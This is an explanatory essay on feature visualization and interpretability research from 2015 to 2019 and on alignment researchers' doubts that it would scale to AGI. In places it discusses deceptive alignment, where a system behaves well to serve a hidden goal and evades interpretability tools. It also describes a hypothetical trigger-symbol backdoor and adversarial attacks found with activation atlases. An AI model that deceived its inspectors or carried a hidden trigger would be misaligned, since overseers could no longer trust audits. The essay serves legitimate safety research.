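# Doubts in the AI Alignment Community That Visualizing Image Classifiers Would Help Align AGI, 2016 to 2019

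## Feature visualization and the hopes and doubts around it, 2015 to 2019

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher uses a computer to generate an image that activates that part as strongly as possible, then looks at the image. Between 2015 and 2019, a small group of people, most of them at Google and later OpenAI, turned this from a curiosity into a working method for image classifiers, the networks that identify what a picture shows. Some of them hoped this kind of work would one day help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. No such system existed, and image classifiers were far from being one.

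Many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to get advanced AI to act as its makers intend, doubted that visualizing image classifiers would help much. Some thought that methods for classifiers would not carry over to systems that plan and act. Others expected the methods to stop working as networks grew more capable, or thought that a deceptive system would evade them, or that even a well-understood system might not be safe.

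### Image classifiers

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. It passes on the result, which is called its activation. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the classifier picks the label whose neuron has the highest activation.

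An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. During training, the network processes millions of labelled photographs, and the algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right labels score higher. By the end, the network labels new photographs well, but its makers can't make sense of its millions of weights at first sight, even though they can print them out.

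A convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, applies the same neuron to every patch of the image, so a single detector for curved edges, for example, produces a map of activations. Researchers call such a detector a channel. In the standard account, given in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the first layers may pick out edges and corners, the middle layers shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few layers whole things such as buildings. Most of the research described here used one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

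### Making the picture

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) credit Erhan, Bengio and others with the 2009 version for artificial networks.

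To visualize what a neuron in a trained network responds to, a researcher freezes the network's weights and starts with an image of random noise. The computer calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the neuron's activation, and how steeply. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The computer changes the whole image by a small step along the gradient, recalculates the slopes, and repeats. This process is called gradient ascent. Training uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the image.

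A neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and weights 3 and −1 has the activation $3x_1 - x_2$. The input (1, 0) gives 3, and (0, 1) gives −1. Among all inputs of length 1, the one with the highest activation points in the same direction as the weights. It is roughly (0.95, −0.32), and it gives an activation of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. So the "picture" of this neuron is its weights scaled to length 1. Gradient ascent is unnecessary for a neuron this simple, because a person can read the weights directly. Ten layers up, the weights are no help by themselves, because they apply to the outputs of other neurons, whose weights apply to the outputs of still others. The input image is the first thing in this chain that a person can look at.

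The same example shows why the search needs some restraint. Drop the limit on length and there is no best input at all, since doubling the input doubles the activation. In practice researchers replace the hard limit with a penalty and maximize

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. If $R(x)$ is the squared length $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the best input for the toy neuron is $(3, -1)/2\lambda$, and a $\lambda$ of about 1.58 brings back the answer of length 1.

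The penalty matters much more with real images. CaffeNet, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used for their demonstrations, takes about 155,000 numbers as input, and almost no combination of them looks like a recognizable image. Optimizing without a penalty usually produces fine-grained noise. The classifier labelled one such image, which a person would take for static, "bell pepper". A common penalty $R(x)$ therefore adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees before every step, to weed out patterns that excite the neuron only in one exact alignment. Their images took 2,560 steps each.

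Olah and colleagues acknowledged a tradeoff in how strong to make the penalty. A weak penalty leaves noise in the picture. A strong one, such as forcing the image to come from a second network that has learned to generate realistic photographs, gives much prettier results but makes it hard to tell how much of the picture reflects the neuron and how much the generator. They chose a middle course, using smoothing and jostling but no generator.

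People also look up the real photographs that activate a neuron most, but photographs contain many things at once. If a neuron fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A synthetic image contains little except what raises the neuron's activation.

A single synthetic image can also mislead. One GoogLeNet neuron produced an image that looked like the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had fur. Real photographs broadly supported the idea that the neuron responded to fur, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur. I think this is the method at its best, because a synthetic image suggests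 a guess that ordinary photographs can disprove.

Other neurons had no such simple interpretation. One responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Olah and colleagues wrote that such examples suggest neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks, but that they had almost no idea how to choose better ones.

### From DeepDream to activation atlases

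The public first saw these pictures in June 2015, when Mordvintsev and colleagues, then at Google, published *Inceptionism*. They started with noise and adjusted it until a classifier detected a banana or an ant. The resulting images could reveal mistakes in what a network had learned. When they visualized "dumbbell", the images came out with muscular arms attached. The network had learned the two as one object, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They also altered photographs to amplify whatever a layer already detected in them, which filled clouds with birds and dogs. Two weeks later the same three people released code in *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the psychedelic style its name.

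*Feature Visualization* followed in November 2017 in Distill, an online journal that Chris Olah had founded to give research of this kind an academic home. It organized a collection of tricks into something like a manual, with an appendix that pictured every channel in GoogLeNet. The paper cautioned that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and proposed using it as one component among several.

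Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) added the other components in March 2018, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside trained networks, which writers of the period often called "transparency". A picture of a neuron gives some idea of what it detects but doesn't show whether that affected the network's answer. So they combined the pictures with attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each neuron contributed to an output. Their version multiplied a neuron's activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the score for a label. This let them identify a floppy-ear detector and estimate how much it contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". They conceded that many attribution methods of the day were unreliable, but argued that theirs was well justified between neighbouring layers, where the relationship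 is close to linear.

The article openly raised the subject of safety. It proposed that people might one day correct a network's reasoning during training, as well as its answers, but also warned that "if we aren't careful, this may lead to the model fooling us". Doubters would emphasize this danger much more strongly.

A year later, in March 2019, Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson at Google published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* with Olah and Ludwig Schubert, who were by then at OpenAI. Single neurons seldom act alone, so an atlas shows combinations. The team ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer, perhaps 512 numbers, for one random patch of each photograph. An algorithm laid the million records out on a flat map with similar ones close together. The team then drew a grid over the map, averaged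 the records in each cell, and made one image for each average. The result is a sort of chart of what the layer can represent, with animal heads in one corner, text in another, and sand shading into water in between. As the team acknowledged, it covers only the activations that the sampled photographs happen to produce.

OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* argued that atlases could improve safety by helping people review neural networks. Engineers can read through critical software before releasing it, but nobody could do this for a neural network. In the company's best example, an atlas of the features that distinguish frying pans from woks showed the expected shapes, but also noodles, which counted in favour of "wok". Pasting noodles into the corner of a frying-pan picture fooled the network 45 percent of the time. Other attacks that people designed using the atlases succeeded more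 often, some of them 93 percent of the time.

I think the noodle example is stronger evidence than any of the prettier pictures, because someone looked inside a network, predicted a mistake nobody had told them about, and made it happen. But the mistake was about cookware, and the system had no aims that could give it a reason to hide anything. OpenAI also limited its conclusion, saying it was more optimistic about interpretability "in vision models in a strong sense" without extending that to other kinds of model.

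### What Olah hoped for

Little was written about how this work was supposed to help with AGI until 1 November 2019, when the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who by then led an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI. Hubinger listed four ways the work could help, in Olah's order of importance.

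- **Auditing.** Before releasing a system, its makers would inspect what it had learned, and throw it away and try again if they found something dangerous (the Clarity team practised by planting flaws in networks for colleagues to find).
- **Deliberate design.** Researchers who understood why their networks worked could build them on purpose, with a better idea of how they might fail, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up.
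- **Feedback on process.** Training could reward a system for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work.
- **Microscopes instead of agents.** An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to reach some end; rather than build one, people could train a network only to predict, look inside it to learn what it had picked up about the world, and do the acting themselves.

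Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he placed most of his hope in the other three. Hubinger also reported that Olah believed a sufficiently patient team could translate a whole network into code that people can follow, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel, and that networks would become easier to understand as their abilities rose part of the way towards human level.

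Hubinger's post is more reliable than most second-hand accounts of someone's opinions because Olah commented on it, calling it "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He asked readers to credit the ideas to a wider circle around Distill (Nick Cammarata, for instance, had coined the term "microscope AI"), but noted that not everyone in that circle shared his opinions about safety. Further down in the comments, he admitted that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

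### Who doubted, and where

The doubters wrote mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Much of their writing was in comments on other people's posts.

There is very little record of these doubts from 2016 and 2017, but a lot from the last months of 2019, much of it prompted by Hubinger's post. People were certainly discussing the subject earlier. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks several people, including Paul Christiano, for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, and Rohin Shah mentioned having argued over related questions in May 2019. But what sceptics thought in 2016 can only be inferred from what they wrote three years later, when the atlases were out and the optimists had more results to show. The evidence for how widespread the doubt was is also partly second-hand.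 Hubinger wrote that Olah differed from many others in AI safety in thinking very strong interpretability possible at all. Daniel Filan, nominating Hubinger's post for a review of the year's best writing, called its way of thinking "underrated" among the safety researchers around LessWrong.

The most general pessimism came from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, then its director, compared alignment to computer security, where a system has to withstand an intelligent search for its weak points. They wrote little about pictures of neurons. According to Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, they thought there was probably no workable way to keep advanced machine learning from producing powerful optimizers that would exploit the system around them, and were looking for a different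 basis for AI.

Pace, who worked on LessWrong and described himself as a layman in machine learning, wrote that post in late 2019 to argue that seeing more clearly inside AI systems might make them more useful without making them more secure. In the same months, Matthew Barnett, another regular on the forums, worried about deceptive alignment, in which a trained system behaves well because it expects this to serve a different goal of its own later. He argued that such a system could exploit whatever interpretability tools left out.

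Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, mostly asked awkward questions. Under Hubinger's post, he asked what it would mean for a translation of a network into code to be "faithful", and whether anyone had tried such a translation on a toy network of 100 neurons.

Christiano, then at OpenAI, was less clearly a doubter. He mattered to the argument mainly because Pace built on his description of how ordinary training might produce systems that seek influence. He was, if anything, encouraging about whether people could understand the inside of a network. Pace quoted him as saying that "not much" can be concluded from a few failed attempts at a problem, since some such problems are solved after ten years of effort.

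Shah and Filan, both doctoral students at Berkeley, took more moderate positions. Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment, thought that people generally build things that work by understanding them, and that the same was true of AI. But his view depended on gradual takeoff, in which AI capability rises in steps small enough to learn from. If he came to expect a discontinuous takeoff, in which capability jumps far ahead at once, he would be "much less optimistic". Filan reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared. He accepted the first three uses as good reasons to do the work and was less sure of microscopes. He thought the post lacked evidence that anyone could succeed with powerful systems, and that a reader could be convinced only by deferring to the optimists.

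### Later tools

Much of the evidence that now bears on these doubts comes from three tools other than feature visualization: circuit analysis, probes and sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a small group of connected neurons or features that together perform an identifiable computation. By 2019 the Clarity team had already found one in which separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs feed into a single detector for dogs facing either way, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) made the search for such groups into a research programme. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect whether that activity represents some property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break the first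 one's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Like the objective for making pictures, its training objective combines a goal with a weighted penalty. The goal is to rebuild the original activity from the features, and the penalty increases with each feature it switches on. Researchers adopted it largely because of neurons like the one for animal faces and car bodies, hoping it would separate the faces and the cars into different features.

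## The argument from understood image classifiers to safe AGI, step by step

Getting from pictures of GoogLeNet's neurons to a safe AGI takes several steps, and any of them could fail. Nobody in 2019 wrote the whole argument down. Pieced together from Hubinger's account of Olah's hopes and the replies it drew, it has five premises:

1. People can understand an image classifier.
2. The methods that work on image classifiers carry over to other kinds of system.
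3. The methods keep working as systems become more capable.
4. The methods work even on a system that has a reason to hide something.
5. Understanding a system lets people make it safe.

Dai and Filan both questioned the claim about image classifiers, though it sounds like the safest of the five. Dai asked what would count as a faithful account of a network. In a review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan noted that an unrestrained search produces unrecognizable images, and took this as a sign that people don't really know what the neurons represent.

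Olah often heard that his methods wouldn't carry over to other models. In what he called the "classic response", a critic grants the progress on vision models but points to some difference in other models, which might be a lack of visual features, a memory of earlier inputs, learning from rewards, planning, size, or the use of language.

Filan and Dai doubted the premise about rising capability. Filan did not expect a method that involved inspecting every neuron by hand to scale, and Dai predicted that a human-level network would translate into "spaghetti code". Shah was more hopeful, but only if takeoff was gradual. Barnett's worry about deceptive alignment applies to the premise about hiding, and Pace's doubts about security apply to the premise about safety. Dai also doubted the safety premise, because he thought that correcting a network's reasoning during training amounted to "programming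 by nudging", a very inefficient way to program.

Few advocates claimed all five premises, and Olah didn't. He thought the classic response was "a pretty reasonable concern", more so for some values of X than for others, and said one could imagine this line of work hitting a wall and never helping with more powerful systems. He expected networks to become harder to understand again somewhere past human level. Hubinger's description of auditing assumed that the system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Even the premise about image classifiers had not yet been established. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a computer vision audience, Olah (2020) wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and challenged the field to fully understand just one.

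If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. This somewhat understates the optimists' case, because the work could be useful even if some premises were false. An audit that catches failures that don't involve deception, such as a network learning the wrong proxy for what its makers wanted, is worth having even if a deceptive system could evade it. Olah also wrote that many people in 2013 thought it was impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that critics were changing their standard now that researchers had made some progress.

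### What it means to understand a network

How much progress there had been depends on what "understand" means, and people used the word differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many machine learning papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. He put visualizations in the post-hoc group, so on his scheme a picture of what a neuron responds to doesn't count as transparency.

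Lipton called the strictest form of transparency *simulatability*. A person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once, and to work through every calculation from an input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human limits were tight enough that the ambiguity might cover only a few orders of magnitude. GoogLeNet is well outside that range. It needs about 1.5 billion multiplications per picture, which would take a person about 48 years at one per second without breaks.

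Lipton's weaker notion, *decomposability*, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This is closer to what Olah wanted. GoogLeNet's neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies is a fair example of a part that fails this requirement.

Barnett thought simulatability was the wrong target for alignment. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (September 2019), he observed that if a person can carry out a model's procedure in their head, the model can't be much better at the task than people are. That definition rules out the systems that alignment researchers worry about. So he distinguished *decision simulatability*, where a person can follow the steps and reach the same output, from *theory simulatability*, where a person knows the algorithm well enough to run it on paper, however long that takes. His test was to let someone study the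 algorithm for a few hours, then take the material away and give them a pen and a blank sheet. The blank sheet stops people from copying out a network's weights and multiplying.

Commenters found holes in this. One objected that a person with enough time and paper can simulate any program, neural networks included, so what Barnett wanted was really compressibility, meaning that the algorithm has a short description. Barnett agreed that the two were similar and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name. The usual measure of compressibility, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. The commenter saw a problem with using it here, since a short description might exist that nobody could find in the time available, and later proposed a variant that also charges for running time:

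$$Kt = \min_p \left[\,\text{length}(p) + \log t(p)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is a program that produces the right output and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Because only the logarithm of the time counts, a program that runs a million times longer scores just 20 bits worse. A short algorithm therefore scores better than millions of unrelated weights, even if it is slow.

Another commenter argued that a network is theory simulatable after all, since a person who knew the training data, the training algorithm and the random starting weights could rebuild it. Barnett replied that this makes the training procedure transparent but leaves the trained model as obscure as before, which seems right.

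Filan's *mechanistic transparency* is older than Barnett's distinction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, his group at Berkeley, announced the idea in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). The goal was to turn some or all of a trained network into pseudocode, a program written for human readers, so that developers could check how the network worked before letting it act. In 2020 Barnett summarized the idea as knowing a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs, as opposed to why it gave one particular answer, and Filan agreed. Filan didn't require one person to understand everything, as long as the developers together understood the main subsystems and how these combine, much as a laptop's makers understand a laptop.

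### Four algorithms as test cases

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision, with each answer determining the next question. A full tree three questions deep contains seven questions, and one 20 deep contains 1,048,575, although deciding any single case takes only 20 of them.

Minimax search is a method for two-player games. It looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the end, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. If one move allows replies worth 3 or −5 and another allows replies worth 1 or 2, minimax chooses the second, because its worst case is 1. Monte Carlo tree search instead plays out many sample games, counts who wins, and tries the moves that have done well more often.

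| | Whole model in mind at once (Lipton) | Follow one decision (Barnett) | Run it on blank paper after study (Barnett) | Know how it behaves on any input (Filan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large decision tree | No | Yes, with the tree at hand | No | Depends on the size |
| Minimax search | No, except in tiny games | Too slow | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | No | Too slow | Yes | Yes, by the same reasoning as minimax |

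Large decision trees are the hardest case. Lipton warned that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people often cite trees as the interpretable alternative. Barnett conceded to his commenters that a tree too big to memorize fails the blank-paper test. Someone could easily follow each of a million decisions in a tree and still not know what the tree will do next.

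Small trees aren't always clear either. *Interpretability in ML* describes a tree three questions deep that classifies half of a set of handwritten digits correctly, using the brightness of individual pixels out of the 784 in each image. Anyone can work through it in seconds, but it isn't at all clear why those pixels are the right ones to check. A tree of the same size that used features people recognize, such as the number of corners, made more sense but was much less accurate. So a model can pass every test in the table even if a reader can't tell why it works.

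In the two search methods, the part that is easy to understand may be less interesting than the rest. Strong game-playing programs often use a neural network to score positions. The search around the network is easy to learn, but the scoring, which provides most of the program's skill, remains opaque.

Barnett wasn't sure that mechanistic understanding was the useful kind. He asked Filan to imagine a person and a minimax program each explaining a move in chess. The person talks about wanting to be more aggressive and bringing the bishop in next. The program reports that it analysed 918,912 moves and that this one had the smallest possible loss. Barnett asked which answer helps more in finding mistakes. Filan thought the person's answer would better reveal errors in chess, while the program's would better reveal errors in thinking and was less likely to have been made up afterwards. Filan's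 standard is the relevant one for the argument about AGI, because developers can't try out every situation a powerful system will meet and so need to know what it would do in the untested ones.

### Reverse compilation and the question of faithfulness

Olah's hope was close to Filan's. Hubinger described Olah's as "something like a reverse compilation process". A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a machine, losing the names and comments. Reverse engineers try to recover the readable program. In 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda made the same comparison on AXRP, Filan's podcast, when Filan asked him what his field was.

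Olah broke the task into two steps, which he called "not at all easy". Researchers would first work out what every neuron represents, then make sense of the weights that connect them. A neuron with no known meaning is like a variable with no name, and his team often used feature visualizations as the names. Olah compared the length of the finished code to that of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Nobody has the whole kernel in their head, but different people maintain different parts of it, so a translation that long could satisfy Filan's definition, though never Lipton's strictest one.

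In comments on Hubinger's post, Dai questioned the weak point in the argument. He asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input, or only that it would capture the important elements. He didn't see how an exact match could work, because networks compute with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete, and he wasn't sure the looser kind could work either. He also asked what the earliest meaningful test would be if his toy network wasn't suitable.

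Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. An exact match is nearly impossible, partly because computers round their arithmetic in slightly different ways. Under his working definition, an understood network was faithful if it could act as "a drop-in replacement" for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers could round the weights or delete any that made no difference, but they could not settle for a readable approximation. Goh added that people also understand numerical algorithms that use continuous quantities, such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in photographs. He said the team was skipping the toy example and working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

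Another method of the time shows why Goh's ban on approximations was reasonable. Barnett's post discussed *tree regularization*, which penalizes a network during training if a decision tree would need many questions to imitate it. The resulting trees agreed with their networks 85 to 90 percent of the time. A commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong in the other 10 to 15 percent, and Barnett had no good answer.

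His own standard has a similar but narrower gap. Accuracy is an average over a set of test pictures. Two networks that each label 70 percent of 50,000 photographs correctly could disagree on as many as 30,000 of them, if they make their mistakes on different ones. If someone trained a network to misbehave when a picture contains a rare symbol, and that symbol appears in none of the test pictures, an understood version that left out this behaviour would still match the original's accuracy. Goh's test is demanding as engineering, but passing it would not establish what a network does on every input.

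### Replacement tests since 2019

The most direct attempt on GoogLeNet involved its curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at particular angles. The team chose them partly because artificial curves are easy to generate, which made claims about the neurons easy to check. They were also a test of a larger argument in *Curve Detectors*, that whole networks might be reverse engineered if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits. The paper granted that some neurons were not meaningful.

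By 2020 the team had written a small Python program that set the weights of an artificial network according to their theory of how edges and lines combine into curves. According to Olah, it covered hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made curve detectors with the natural ones and found that both responded about the same way to synthetic curves across a range of sizes and angles.

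This is good evidence that the theory was right, since nobody could have written those weights without a theory. But the weights are well short of a drop-in replacement for the network. Matching the original on drawn curves doesn't show that accuracy on photographs would be unchanged, and curve detectors are among the simpler things in GoogLeNet. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with much better coverage in the early layers than overall. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to those early layers and found that at least some of the neurons that had made no sense by themselves help to represent features that do. That removes one obstacle to understanding the network, but nobody appears to have replaced the whole of it with an understood version.

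Small networks have come much closer. Nanda studied one that had learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that with 113 numbers, 100 plus 20 gives 7. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Nobody had told the network to use the trigonometric algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on this work, includes a deletion test as evidence that it did. Removing the parts that the algorithm uses ruined the network's performance, and removing everything else slightly improved it. That meets Goh's standard, at about the scale Dai had suggested. It also avoids the gap in the standard, because there are only 12,769 possible sums and a computer can check them all. However, the test kept some of the network's own weights rather than replacing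 them with a program that someone had written.

Researchers at IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, worked with colleagues at MIT to build a system called MIPS, which IAIFI describes as turning a trained network into Python code with no human interpretation. It works on small recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and carry some memory forward. If the states of that memory form a grid, MIPS replaces them with whole numbers and searches for a short formula that produces the same transitions. It recovered a program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. Dai had doubted that something continuous could be turned into discrete code, but MIPS did this, at least when the network had learned a discrete procedure.

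For more complicated networks, the results are still descriptions or partial substitutes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains how a recurrent network plans its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and identifies which activations hold the plan and which weights extend it. This is the sort of account Filan wanted, and it goes far beyond explaining how a network detects edges and curves. It is still a weaker achievement than writing a substitute that plays as well as the network.

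In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried substitution on language models by training more readable features to stand in for a large part of a model's internal computation. They called the result a replacement model. Their best version for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next word, or piece of a word, as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, they made the match exact by adding a correction, which consists of the part of the computation that the features don't explain and holds only for that prompt.

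## Whether methods built on image classifiers carry over to language, planning and agents

Hardly anyone expects an AGI to be an image classifier, so critics could accept everything Olah's team had found in GoogLeNet and still doubt that it would help align one. They could argue that models with certain other properties are different. Olah's own examples of such properties were language, planning, recurrence, reinforcement learning, very large size and a lack of visual features. An AGI would probably have most of these at once.

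Some of the differences between image classifiers and agents also make agents more dangerous. In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah said that agents that learn by reinforcement learning raise "a much wider range of accident concerns" than other models. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, explained part of the reason. A network that only models the world doesn't have to predict the effects of its own outputs, and a system that never predicts them can't manipulate anyone. An agent does have to predict them, since even vacuuming a floor requires predicting what motor commands will do. If the methods work only on systems that don't plan, they won't work on the systems where people need them most.

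### Why each difference might matter

Feature visualization works on images because a computer can change a pixel very slightly and calculate whether a neuron's activation rises, and because a person can take in the finished picture at a glance.

Neither is true of text. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token such as "rabbit" can't be adjusted slightly to increase a neuron's activation. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which gradient ascent can adjust, but it usually stops at a point that corresponds to no token. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers and contains the toy neuron described earlier, with activation $3x_1 - x_2$. Gradient ascent arrives at (0.95, −0.32). If the nearest real word is at (1, 0), a researcher can use that word instead, and the activation falls only from 3.16 to 3. But a neuron deep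 in a real network may respond to a combination of ten words, and replacing each with its nearest neighbour can destroy the combination. Trying every sequence is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten.

Shah had a related worry about inputs that people aren't used to looking at, such as DNA sequences. Filan considered this a small problem because specialists usually know what the inputs to their systems mean, and can use that knowledge to work out what each part of a network does in turn, starting with the first.

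Even when a recurrent network's input is an image, no single picture can explain its response, because the response also depends on earlier inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) gives the example of an agent that has learned to take a ball's velocity into account, which requires information from earlier frames.

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, receives rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. ImageNet contains a thousand kinds of thing in all sorts of settings, so a network needs fairly general visual features to tell them apart. But a video game shows the same few objects over and over, so a network may be able to earn its rewards by relying on incidental details of how the artist drew them.

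Methods built on image classifiers are awkward to apply to planning because a plan concerns things that haven't happened. When a dog detector fires, researchers can check whether the photograph contains a dog. If a neuron represents a rook move two turns from now, nothing on the board shows that move, and the player may never make it. A network's size matters mainly because larger networks take people more work to study.

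### Olah's reply and Filan's prediction

Olah replied that critics risked moving the goalposts after the unexpected progress on vision since 2013. He called this "a small consideration", which seems about right. The progress shows that people had underestimated this kind of research at least once, but it is only weak evidence about language or planning, because the success with images may have depended on conveniences that text and plans lack. Olah's argument also assumes that researchers had come to understand vision models, which Dai and Filan questioned.

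Olah's account of his own career is probably better evidence. He made many false starts in his first three years or so of trying to understand networks, including visualizing very small ones. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to learn how to use the technique as a scientific tool. Anyone who had judged the field by his early results would have given up too soon. But his history suggests that each new domain might take years. Olah also acknowledged that he had been lucky in his collaborators and employers.

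In the spring of 2020, Shah suggested that networks other than image classifiers would probably be harder to understand, especially those that outperform people. He mentioned the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished experts. Filan went further than Olah and disagreed, because he thought planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people could express mathematically.

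Minimax illustrates his point because it can be described completely in a few sentences, whereas nobody has written down a short rule for telling a terrier from a spaniel. If a network has learned something like minimax, researchers can search it for parts they already know how to describe. But a network could play chess well by combining thousands of rules of thumb, and these might be no easier to describe precisely than rules of thumb for recognizing dogs. So the prediction depends on what networks learn from tasks that require planning.

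### An agent that learned from rewards

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on the video game CoinRun. Olah guided the project. The player runs and jumps through a level, dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies, to reach a coin at the far end. The game generates every level at random from the same set of objects.

The team trained a convolutional network for about 2 billion time steps. At each step, the network received one 64×64-pixel image and produced a probability for each possible action, along with an estimate of how likely the player was to reach the coin. The team left out recurrence to avoid having to visualize several frames at once, and had the game draw the player's speed in a corner of each image. The experiment therefore changed how the network learned but kept the kind of input that had worked so well with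 GoogLeNet.

Feature visualization failed on the CoinRun network, producing "only featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues tried jostling the image more and less, penalizing extreme colours, randomly varying how the game drew its objects, and adding noise, but none of it noticeably helped. They attributed the failure to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. The network can identify objects from small arrangements of pixels, a shortcut that works on images from the game but behaves unpredictably on other images, and gradient ascent searches mostly among those other images.

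So the team used real frames from the game. They used an algorithm to condense the neurons of one layer into a handful of features, then looked up the frames that activated each feature most. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Attribution then showed how each feature affected the network's estimate of success. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

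To check these interpretations, the team edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the agent's failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while its other failures hardly changed. As with the noodles in the frying pan, the researchers had predicted behaviour by looking inside the network. But the edit only partly blinded the agent. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the unedited agent failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them. The edit had caused only about two-fifths as many extra failures, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had missed. A developer who removed a dangerous feature in this way could leave much of the dangerous ability in place.

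Hilton and colleagues could read features well in only one of the network's five convolutional layers, the one that located objects. The game also varied little besides the arrangement of objects. This led them to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of its input, such as the objects in it, if and only if the training data varies enough in that aspect. A network trained on only a few levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need to learn features that would apply to other levels.

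To test this, they trained two networks at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network. The table gives averages over the networks and judges.

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
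| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

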